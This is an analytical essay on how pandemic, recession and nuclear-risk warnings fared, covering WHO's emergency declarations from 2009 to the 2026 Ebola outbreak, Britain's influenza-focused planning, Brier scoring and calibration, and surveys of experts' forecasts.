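The Board warned of a fast-moving, lethal respiratory disease, whether natural or man-made. It thought such a pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. The death toll was a scenario that drew on the 1918 influenza rather than a forecast, and the Board gave no probability.

The Board chose the right kind of disease, and its economic estimate was fairly close. In January 2020 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by about 3% that year, but it shrank by about 3%. But a first annual report can't show that a danger has risen, because there is no earlier report to compare it with. In a speech recorded in WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019), director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that pandemic influenza was what kept him awake at night.

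The report called for seven urgent actions, mainly by heads of government, lenders and donors, and the United Nations. Past experience gave little reason to expect quick results. The report reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. The foreword, which Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board* reproduces, blames a "cycle of panic and neglect".

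China reported its cluster of pneumonia cases fifteen weeks later. There is little sign that any government changed its plans in between. The Board had set September 2020 as the date for checking progress, a reasonable schedule for building laboratories and raising money but far too slow for this pandemic.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Independently of the Board, the British government had assessed national risks for years and ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest. In the public version of its assessment from 2017, it estimated that such a pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the United Kingdom. It listed other new infectious diseases separately and expected an outbreak of one to kill up to 100 people. COVID-19, which was a new infectious disease of this second kind, killed more than 200,000.

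Putting influenza first was defensible. Leaving aside HIV, which spreads much more slowly, influenza had caused all four of the pandemics usually counted since 1918, while the coronavirus behind the SARS outbreak of 2003 had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. The mistake was to treat the small size of past coronavirus outbreaks as a rough limit on the size of the next one.

The choice of disease mattered because the plans depended on it. Britain's pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza from spreading, so planners concentrated on treating the sick, buying antiviral drugs and vaccines, and coping with the dead. They had not prepared for large-scale testing and contact tracing, or thought through what a lockdown would involve. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, South Korea had made it easier to approve new tests quickly,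 and it did so in early 2020.

The public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, began with these preparations. In *Module 1 Report*, Hallett (2024) found that officials had relied too much on a single scenario, planned for the effects of a disease instead of ways to prevent its spread, and paid too little attention to vulnerable people and to how one failure can cause another. They had also failed to connect the risk assessment properly to a strategy. Ministers heard too narrow a range of advice and did not challenge it enough. Hallett partly blamed groupthink, as the IMF's evaluators had after 2008.

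The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* summed this up by saying that the country had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". That is slightly unfair to the planners, because some of their influenza preparations were useful against any respiratory disease, and it is easy to name the right disease afterwards. But Hallett's objection to using one scenario doesn't depend on knowing which disease would come. A planner in 2015 could have asked what would happen if there were no vaccine and the next virus spread more slowly than influenza, or people without symptoms passed it on.

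The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a new approach that would assess a wider range of risks. The UK government has since said that it has designed a national program of exercises and strengthened its national risk assessment, with more challenge from outsiders.

### How the formal alarm works

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, give WHO a formal alarm with an unwieldy name, the Public Health Emergency of International Concern. An outbreak qualifies if it is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. None of these conditions contains a number. WHO's director-general makes the decision, usually in this order:

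1. A country reports an unusual outbreak, or WHO learns of one and asks about it.
2. The director-general consults the country and convenes an emergency committee of outside experts.
3. The committee advises on whether the outbreak meets the conditions and on what governments should do.
4. The director-general decides, and issues temporary recommendations that governments are free to ignore.

The committee only advises, so the director-general can overrule it. In practice, until 2022, every director-general followed its advice.

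WHO's emergency alarm has an unusually coarse scale for a barometer. Until September 2025 its only two settings were emergency and no emergency, so a committee that thought there was a 40% chance of a global emergency could not use the alarm to express that. The yes-or-no form also made the decision harder, because either answer can do harm. Countries often respond to a declaration by banning travelers or goods from the affected place, although WHO usually advises against it, and busy officials may take a decision not to declare an emergency as reassurance.

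By December 2026, WHO had declared an international health emergency nine times: for influenza in 2009, polio, Ebola three times, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox twice. It called only the influenza and COVID-19 outbreaks pandemics. A declaration means that an outbreak needs international help, not that it will reach every country, so the other seven were not necessarily false alarms. But anyone who took each declaration as a forecast of a pandemic would have been wrong seven times out of nine. The polio emergency began in May 2014, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, and was still in force at the emergency committee's 45th meeting in May 2026.

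### From 22 January to 11 March 2020

The emergency committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, two days after Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. Its members split almost evenly over whether to declare an international emergency, and they were still divided when they met again the next day at Tedros's request. Those who thought it too early cited the small number of cases abroad and the "restrictive and binary nature" of the alarm. The committee suggested that WHO consider adding an intermediate level.

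On the day that China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, Tedros did not declare a global emergency. He said that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one, and that it might become one. Unlike the American estimates of 1962 and 1984, WHO's statement disclosed the disagreement, to its credit, though not as its main message.

A week later, the virus had passed from person to person in four countries outside China. The committee met again on 30 January, and this time it advised a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. The figures below are those WHO had at each point:

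| Date in 2020 | Reported cases worldwide | Outside China | WHO's decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 23 January | 584 | 9 | No emergency |
| 30 January | 7,834 | 98 | Emergency |
| 11 March | About 118,000 | About 37,000 | "Pandemic" |

When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, he complained of "alarming levels of inaction". The word had no legal force; Think Global Health points out that the regulations did not define a pandemic at the time. The official alarm, which did have legal standing, had already been in effect for 41 days, so Tedros was using the word to convey a warning that the alarm had failed to convey.

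The January declaration changed little, as Britain's risk assessments show. On the day WHO made it, the country's chief medical officers raised their assessment of the risk to the public from "low" to "moderate". They did not raise it to "high" until 12 March, the day after Tedros used the word "pandemic". Several governments announced severe restrictions over the next two weeks. The word may have helped prompt them, but cases and deaths in Europe were also rising steeply, and Italy had imposed a national lockdown two days before Tedros spoke.

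In its main report of May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak probably met the conditions for an emergency by 22 January, so WHO could have declared one at least a week earlier. It was harsher about the delay that followed, when most countries chose to "wait and see", and regarded February as a month of lost opportunity. The Panel also criticized the regulations for holding WHO back, and wanted future declarations to be based on published criteria and, for respiratory infections, on the precautionary principle.

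The second delay did more harm. If infections in a country double every six days, they grow about 2.5-fold during an eight-day delay and more than 100-fold during a 41-day delay. An earlier declaration would have reduced the total only if governments had also acted earlier, and their behavior in February gives little reason to think most would have. The Panel's criticism of WHO is still sound, because the committee had met to judge a risk, and a small number of foreign cases in a fast-growing epidemic is weak evidence that the number will stay small.

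### The influenza pandemic of 2009

WHO had been much quicker in 2009. A new strain of H1N1 influenza, or "swine flu", appeared in Mexico and the United States that April. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, used the alarm for the first time on 25 April, declaring an emergency the day the committee first met.

WHO had a separate six-phase scale for influenza. It moved to phase 4 on 27 April and two days later to phase 5, which meant sustained spread in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6, a full pandemic, also required sustained spread in a second region. Chan declared it on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases.

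The phase definitions did not take into account how ill people became. Chan said on 11 June that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least at first, but "phase 6" sounded like the worst possible news. Some European governments had signed advance contracts committing them to buy vaccine once WHO declared phase 6. A declaration based on geographical spread therefore triggered spending that made sense only against a severe disease. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people.

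Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 influenza pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that about 284,000 people died in the first year, which is within the range for seasonal influenza. About 80% of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people, so the pandemic took more years of life than seasonal influenza would with the same number of deaths.

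Critics made three main accusations in 2010. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly said WHO had caused unjustified fear and wasted public money. Others said WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to fit a mild virus. Its website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until staff removed the description in May 2009, shortly before WHO declared phase 6. Finally, the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier advice on pandemic drugs had done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers. WHO added to the suspicion by keeping the names of most emergency committee members secret until August 2010.

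In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or that anyone had acted improperly. Its best argument was that a WHO that wanted to help vaccine makers would have hurried to declare phase 6, but Chan waited until the evidence of spread in several regions was undeniable. The committee also found that severity had never been part of the formal definition of the phases. The loose description on WHO's website contradicted that definition, and WHO blundered by removing it quietly.

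WHO had convened this review of itself, which is a reason for some caution, but the reviewers still criticized the secrecy about names, the needlessly complicated phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with a simpler scheme and told countries to assess risk themselves.

Phase 6 was correct as a statement about spread, because the virus did reach the whole world, but the warning was wrong as most of the public understood it, and WHO had chosen a scale that invited the misunderstanding. The cost of responding should also be judged by what officials knew in April and May, when early reports from Mexico suggested a far deadlier disease. The review committee's broadest conclusion, that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency, attracted less attention than the accusations.

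### Did 2009 make officials slower in 2020?

WHO may have hesitated to raise later alarms because it had been criticized for the 2009 influenza alarm, but the evidence is circumstantial. WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency after Guinea confirmed its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and many people at the time linked the delay to the criticism over influenza. In late February 2020, Tedros said that using the word "pandemic" carelessly had no tangible benefit and could spread unjustified fear. The memory of 2009 could explain his remark, but a cautious official might have said the same thing without it.

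The French state held well over a billion masks in 2009 but only about 117 million surgical masks for adults at the start of 2020. Ridicule of the health minister's vaccine purchases probably made large stockpiles harder to defend. But French officials also moved responsibility for masks to employers, partly to save money, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the ridicule.

Embarrassment over 2009 could plausibly have slowed responses in 2020, and probably did in some ministries, but nobody has measured the effect. The committee members who resisted a declaration in January 2020 gave reasons that had nothing to do with influenza, and nobody has shown that the countries most embarrassed in 2009 were slowest in 2020. Governments also had many other motives for waiting, including the cost of acting and doubt about whether the virus would reach them.

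### A new highest level

WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024, and these came into force on 19 September 2025, but WHO still cannot compel any country to act. New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* reported that 11 of the 196 countries had rejected them. The United States was one of them, as ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025) recorded that July.

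The main change to the alarm is a second, higher setting called a "pandemic emergency". As set out by PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, and in the legal text, it is an emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
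- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The middle two conditions address the complaint about 2009 by taking severity into account. The 2009 influenza met the condition on spread but would probably have failed the others once doctors knew how mild it was. The reform does less to fix the problem of January 2020. The divided committee had asked for a level below an emergency, and negotiators discussed adding one, an "early action alert", but left it out. Members who thought it was too early to declare an emergency would still have had to choose between yes and no.

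Now that an emergency is only the second-highest level, a director-general might declare one sooner, which would be an indirect benefit. And because the new conditions refer to "high risk", WHO could in principle declare a pandemic emergency before the harm occurs. Whether it would have done so on 30 January 2020, with 98 known cases outside China, depends on how it interprets "high risk". The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* sets no numerical threshold, though in an accompanying resolution the Assembly asks WHO to develop its method of assessing risk for these decisions.

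### The Ebola emergency of 2026

Tedros declared the first new emergency under the amended rules on 17 May 2026, over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. He acted without waiting for a committee, which WHO (2026) described as a first for any director-general. The committee met two days later and agreed with him. In 2022 he had overruled a divided committee to declare an emergency over mpox.

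In 2026 Tedros treated the lack of information as a reason to act, much as the Independent Panel had recommended, whereas some advisers in January 2020 had treated it as a reason to wait. Laboratories had confirmed only eight Ebola cases in the Congo and two in Uganda, with another 246 suspected. But in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros noted that 8 of the first 13 samples had tested positive, that the two Ugandan patients had no apparent link to each other, and that health workers were dying. All this pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected, and he was right about the size.

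He also considered the new highest level and rejected it, with the committee's agreement. WHO rejected it again in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A comparison with the two pandemics shows why:

| Outbreak | Spread | Share of people who died |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | 74 countries by 11 June 2009 | About 0.02% of those infected |
| COVID-19 | 114 countries by 11 March 2020 | Roughly 0.5–1% of those infected, in the first wave in rich countries |
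| Ebola, 2026 | Four African countries by mid-November 2026 | 48.9% of confirmed cases |

The Ebola percentage is not strictly comparable, because confirmed cases leave out people who were never tested. An outbreak this deadly can overwhelm a country's hospitals and still fall short of the definition if it stays mostly in one country. WHO has therefore shown it can decline to use the new level. No virus that spreads like COVID-19 has appeared since the level was introduced, so nobody knows whether WHO would use it in time for one.

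The alarm came quickly once doctors had identified the virus, but about three months after the virus began to circulate. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, reported several causes of the delay. The outbreak began in Ituri, a province at war, and the early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. The usual test kit was designed for the more common Zaire strain and didn't detect this one, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometers to the only laboratory in the country that could identify it. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that countries are responsible for detecting outbreaks and WHO only supports them. His account of the rules is fair, but it means that the alarm depends on surveillance WHO doesn't control.

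The events that followed were closer to those of 2020. *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a statement The Independent Panel issued 100 days after the declaration, called it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. Donors had pledged $1.3 billion, more than twice the cost of the official plan to the end of November, but a tracker run by WHO and Africa's public health agency showed only $333 million paid out. It showed about $750,000 of the $66.5 million needed for treating patients. The tracker is incomplete, and the African agency gave a much higher total for money released, but health workers in the Congo also reported that they had not been paid. By 24 November, the country had recorded more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

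## Expert surveys that gave numbers: COVID-19, recessions and nuclear attack

WHO's advisers in January 2020 could only recommend for or against declaring an emergency, but other experts have given numerical estimates. That spring, two research teams asked scientists how many people COVID-19 would infect or kill. Every quarter since 1968, American forecasters have estimated the probability that output will fall. In 2005, a US senator published security experts' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack. Anyone can compare these estimates with what happened, although we learn very little from the comparison when the event is as rare as a nuclear attack.

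### How to score a forecast

Describing a risk in words can leave its size unclear. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of nuclear experts, gives the example of the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy that it was "a fair chance", and he reportedly thought the odds were favorable. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. An adviser who uses such a phrase can claim to have been right whatever happens. The keepers of the Doomsday Clock can do the same, since they have published no rule for turning minutes into probabilities.

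A probability can be scored with one line of arithmetic. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an economist puts the chance of a recession at 30% and the recession comes, the score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If it doesn't come, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

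A single score proves little, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but the average over many forecasts is informative. Forecasters also get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. An economist who believes the chance is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if she says so (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). Saying 10% to sound reassuring would raise it to 0.25, and saying zero would raise it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

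Forecasts of a quantity, such as a number of deaths, usually come as a range. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% ranges will contain the true figure. If only six in ten do, the forecaster is overconfident and should give wider ranges. If all of a hundred do, the ranges are probably too wide. A range also has to be narrow enough to be useful, since one from zero to the entire population would always contain the true number of deaths.

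Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites an analysis of roughly 5,000 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges came from 27 studies, mostly of experienced professionals judging questions in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the true value.

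### British forecasts of COVID-19

Recchia and colleagues ran their own survey in April 2020, about two weeks after Britain's first lockdown began. They recruited 140 experts in the United Kingdom through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. They also surveyed 2,086 laypeople. Everyone gave a best estimate for each of four questions, then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

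| Question, for the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Laypeople whose range held it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COVID-19 deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | About 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

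If the experts had been well calibrated, 75% of their ranges on each question would have contained the outcome. They did best on the British fatality rate, for which early estimates already existed, and worst on total deaths, which also depended on what the government and the public would do over the next eight months.

Laypeople did much worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a test of numeracy. Their median forecast of deaths was not far below the experts', but only because they greatly overestimated the virus's fatality rate and greatly underestimated how many people it would infect, and these errors partly canceled out. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on a British survey from March 2020, similarly reports that health workers forecast better than other respondents but still too low.

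The test has several weaknesses. The questions overlap, since Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections from deaths and an estimated fatality rate. They also asked for a best estimate before the range, which tends to narrow people's ranges. Their experts were not necessarily the people advising ministers, who might have been more or less careful. There is some reason to fear they were less careful, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that experts who advised policymakers and appeared in the media more often were also more overconfident about world politics.

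Experts were sometimes too pessimistic. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, published forecasts tended to be too high, and only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. A study of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident rather than overconfident, possibly because they had to answer for their mistakes.

### American forecasts, week by week

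*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes surveys that started earlier and asked a narrower group. From 18 February to 11 May 2020, McAndrew and Reich ran 13 weekly surveys of people who build or interpret models of infectious disease. Forty-one experts took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a set of probabilities, averaged them with equal weight and sent the results to state and federal health agencies.

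In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the panel's combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802. The panel's Brier scores on the two questions were about 0.12 and 0.30 (lower is better). Someone who gave more than 250,000 deaths a 5% chance would have scored 0.90 on the second question. A computer model the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths.

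This was a useful warning that gave a specific size and probability and went directly to officials. But it came six weeks after WHO declared an emergency, so it is evidence that experts could judge the scale of a pandemic already under way. The surveys could not show whether anyone had anticipated it.

The experts were slower to grasp how fast the virus was spreading. In the first four surveys, their median forecast of reported cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the remaining nine, the average error was only 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that average. The weekly feedback that McAndrew and Reich began sending the experts on 9 March probably helped, but forecasting also became easier in April as growth in reported cases slowed.

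All 13 of the combined 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the true number. A perfectly calibrated panel would do this only about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³, if the weeks were independent), and McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide. The typical individual expert did worse in the first five surveys than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers that any expert had suggested.

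Recchia and colleagues describe the same surveys less favorably. They found that two of the panel's 80% ranges had missed. For 29 March, the range ran from 10,500 to 81,500 cases, and the true number was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible. A simple example shows how an 80% range can miss when a 90% range does not:

- Nine experts are certain that there will be between 10,000 and 50,000 cases. A tenth is certain that there will be between 100,000 and 200,000.
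- Averaging their probabilities gives the tenth expert's range a 10% chance.
- An 80% range leaves out the top 10% of the probability, so it ends at 50,000.
- A 90% range leaves out only the top 5%, so it ends at 150,000.

If the true number is 140,000, the averaged forecast's 90% range contains it, even though nine of the ten experts were wrong. This kind of average is valuable because it still reflects the outcomes that only a minority of experts feared.

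McAndrew and Reich also asked for conditional forecasts, the kind that Bussière recommends for financial warnings. In late April the experts predicted that Georgia would have about 1,040 new cases a day in mid-May if it loosened its restrictions further, and about 490 if it didn't. The first forecast was off by 75% and the second by 18%. Georgia had already started to reopen, but McAndrew and Reich counted it as the stricter case because the state extended an order for people at high risk to stay at home. How accurate the experts appeared depended on that classification.

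*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two later studies that compared people's COVID-19 forecasts with those of computer models, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the United Kingdom. In both, people predicted cases better than the models did but predicted deaths less well. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which may be why the models predicted them better.

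### How economists forecast recessions

Recessions are frequent enough to test forecasters. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines the average forecasts of private economists for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as any year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Share of recession forecasts that were right |
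|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

By April of the year before each recession, economists had predicted none of the 70 that preceded the global recession of 2008–09. The IMF did almost as badly, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions by that stage. The economist Andrew Brigden said in BNN Bloomberg (2019) that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

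The count is a little harsh, because it uses forecasts of growth instead of probabilities. An economist might see a 60% chance of 2.5% growth and a 40% chance of a 2% fall. That averages to 0.7% growth, so An and colleagues would record that the economist foresaw no recession. But this can't excuse most of the misses, because in April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%, close to what economists predicted in any other year. They usually began to lower their forecasts around the middle of that year, but in steps that were too small.

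An and colleagues suggest that economists may lack the information to predict a recession, or may lack the incentive because a false alarm could damage their reputations. They lean somewhat toward the first explanation because economists missed strong booms in much the same way, which a fear of sounding gloomy would not explain.

Each quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks panelists to estimate the probability that American output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The average estimate for the quarter after the survey is called the "anxious index", as the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* explains. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that the index gives the chance of a decline in output in one quarter, not the chance of a recession.

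Before the 2008 crisis, most forecasters expected growth to continue. Gavin's *Economic Forecasts* reports that in early 2007 both public and private forecasts showed the economy growing at close to its normal pace that year and the next. At a Chicago Fed symposium on 30 November 2007, attended by more than 100 economists and analysts, participants forecast that growth in 2008 would be roughly the same as in the previous two years. The committee that dates American recessions later decided that one had begun in December 2007.

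By February 2008 the Philadelphia panel was much more worried, as The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reported. The 50 forecasters put the chance of a contraction at 47% for that quarter and 43% for the next. They still expected growth of 1.8% for the year, and a news report on the survey, *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*, quoted the survey's statement that "the forecasters are not predicting a contraction". The near-even odds were a serious warning, but the growth forecast and the headline obscured it.

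The score for that 47% depends on which growth figures are used. The first official figures showed the economy growing slightly in early 2008, but later revisions turned this into a fall. The Brier score is 0.22 on the first figures and 0.28 on the revised ones, close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. The panel forecast growth of 2.8% for 2009, but output fell by about 3%. The panelists were still catching up with the downturn in February 2009, five months after Lehman Brothers failed. The Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009) shows that they had cut their forecast for the current quarter from an annual rate of −1.1% to −5.2% in three months.

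Over the long run, these probabilities have been slightly too high. Liow calculates in *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index*, an investment firm's commentary, that the index has averaged 19%, while output fell in 14% of quarters. This is reasonable calibration overall, but someone who said 14% every quarter would have matched the average exactly without ever warning of a fall, so the index is useful only if it rises at the right times.

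The index often rises just before recessions. In February 2001 it stood at 32%, a month before one began. But according to Yardeni QuickTakes, an investors' newsletter, it reached 47.2% in late 2022, higher than the 43% of February 2008, and the economy grew in the following quarter. Any warning threshold low enough to catch the recessions of 2001 and 2008 would therefore also have given a false alarm in 2022. Because the index covers only one quarter ahead, even a correct warning leaves little time to do anything about the banks.

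### The Lugar survey of nuclear risk

Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at an average of 16.4% within five years and 29.2% within ten. The medians were lower, at 10% and 20%, because a few experts gave very high figures. For the ten-year question, one expert answered zero and four answered 100%. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

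No nuclear attack occurred during the decade. The four experts who were certain of one were wrong, but the outcome is only weak evidence against the average estimate of 29.2%, which implied a 70.8% chance of no attack.

A decade without an attack is still some evidence against them. It had a 70.8% chance of happening if the true risk was 29.2%, and a 99% chance if the risk was 1%. Someone who in 2005 thought these two risks equally likely should therefore have raised the probability of the lower one from 50% to 58% by the end of the decade (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.708)).

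A more extreme forecast is easier to reject, but one year may still be too short to do it. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%. A year without an explosion would be weak evidence against his forecast, which gave that outcome an 80% chance. A decade without one would be stronger evidence if he had meant the figure to apply every year, because it would have had only an 11% chance. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, pointed out that this rate would make an explosion nearly 90% likely over ten years.

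Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and these answers are easier to check. On average, the experts expected 1.8 new nuclear states within five years, 4.0 within ten and 7.5 within twenty. The only new nuclear state was North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006. The five-year forecast was quite good, but the twenty-year forecast was more than seven times too high. In December 2009, near the end of the five-year period, one of the respondents listed the group's gloomy predictions in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

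This is better evidence that the experts were too pessimistic than the absence of an attack is, but it is not conclusive. The three forecasts overlap, so they amount to one large error rather than three. Governments also worked hard to keep Iran from building a bomb, which may explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2024

Williams and colleagues conducted the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The respondents were 110 experts, 401 members of the public and 41 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

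| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1%–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15%–2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1%–35% |

The experts' median was 5%, five times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more.

Neither group is clearly more believable. The superforecasters have a proven record and spent longer on the surveys, about 13 hours against the experts' 7.5. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that cover only the next one to six months and usually concern much more common events. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, though people who fear nuclear war may be more likely to choose that career. The two groups did not differ significantly on four disputed issues, including whether nuclear deterrence is robust,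 so those issues probably don't explain the gap.

Waiting will not settle it either. If there is no catastrophe by 2045, the experts' median will have a Brier score of 0.0025 and the superforecasters' 0.0001. The superforecasters will have the lower, and so better, score, but the probability they gave to that outcome was only about 4% higher than the experts' (0.99 ÷ 0.95).

Scoring forecasts exposes overconfidence quickly when events are frequent. McAndrew and Reich could see within a month that their experts were underestimating weekly COVID-19 cases, and An and colleagues had 153 recessions to examine. Scoring forecasts of nuclear war reveals almost nothing within a human lifetime. If the Lugar survey's average rate of about 3.4% a year were correct, the chance of avoiding an attack would not fall below 5% for about 87 years. At the rate implied by the experts' 5% estimate in 2024, the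 chance of avoiding a catastrophe would not fall that low for about 1,200 years.

One option in the meantime is to wait for slower but less drastic events. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long range subjective probability*, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about changes in borders and in which countries had nuclear weapons, but could not finish scoring them until 2022.

Another check is whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% can't also put it at 4% if China invades Taiwan and 3% if it doesn't. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because the answers contradicted each other in this way or conflicted with the written explanations. The discarded answers amounted to fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analyzed. However, consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

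Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the median expert's answers. Earlier research suggests that this method can produce forecasts as accurate as those from people rewarded for predicting the actual outcome. But it mainly rewards knowing what colleagues think, so if everyone in a field shared the same mistake, participants would score best by repeating it.

The most promising check on these forecasts is a set of questions about events before 2030. In one, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a conflict between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 people in a single year, while the median superforecaster gave 6.5%. A group that does well on many such questions will deserve more trust about the wars that might lead to a nuclear catastrophe, but it could still be wrong about how often those wars would turn nuclear.

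## What separated the warnings that worked from those that failed

The table scores each barometer on the five questions. "Late" means after the trouble had started, and a dash means there was no warning to follow up. The table leaves out the two surveys of nuclear experts because no attack has occurred.

| Barometer | Rose beforehand? | Named the mechanism? | In time? | Reached those who could act? | Did they act? |
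|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock, 1962 | No | – | – | – | – |
| US estimate on Cuba, 1962 | No | Partly | – | – | – |
| Doomsday Clock, 1983 | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| KGB index and Operation RYAN, 1983 | False alarm | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| US estimates of the war scare, 1984 | No | Partly | – | – | – |
| IMF Outlook and Stability Report, 2004–08 | Late | Partly | No | Partly | No |
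| IMF Vulnerability Exercise, 2007 | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| IMF Early Warning Exercise, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
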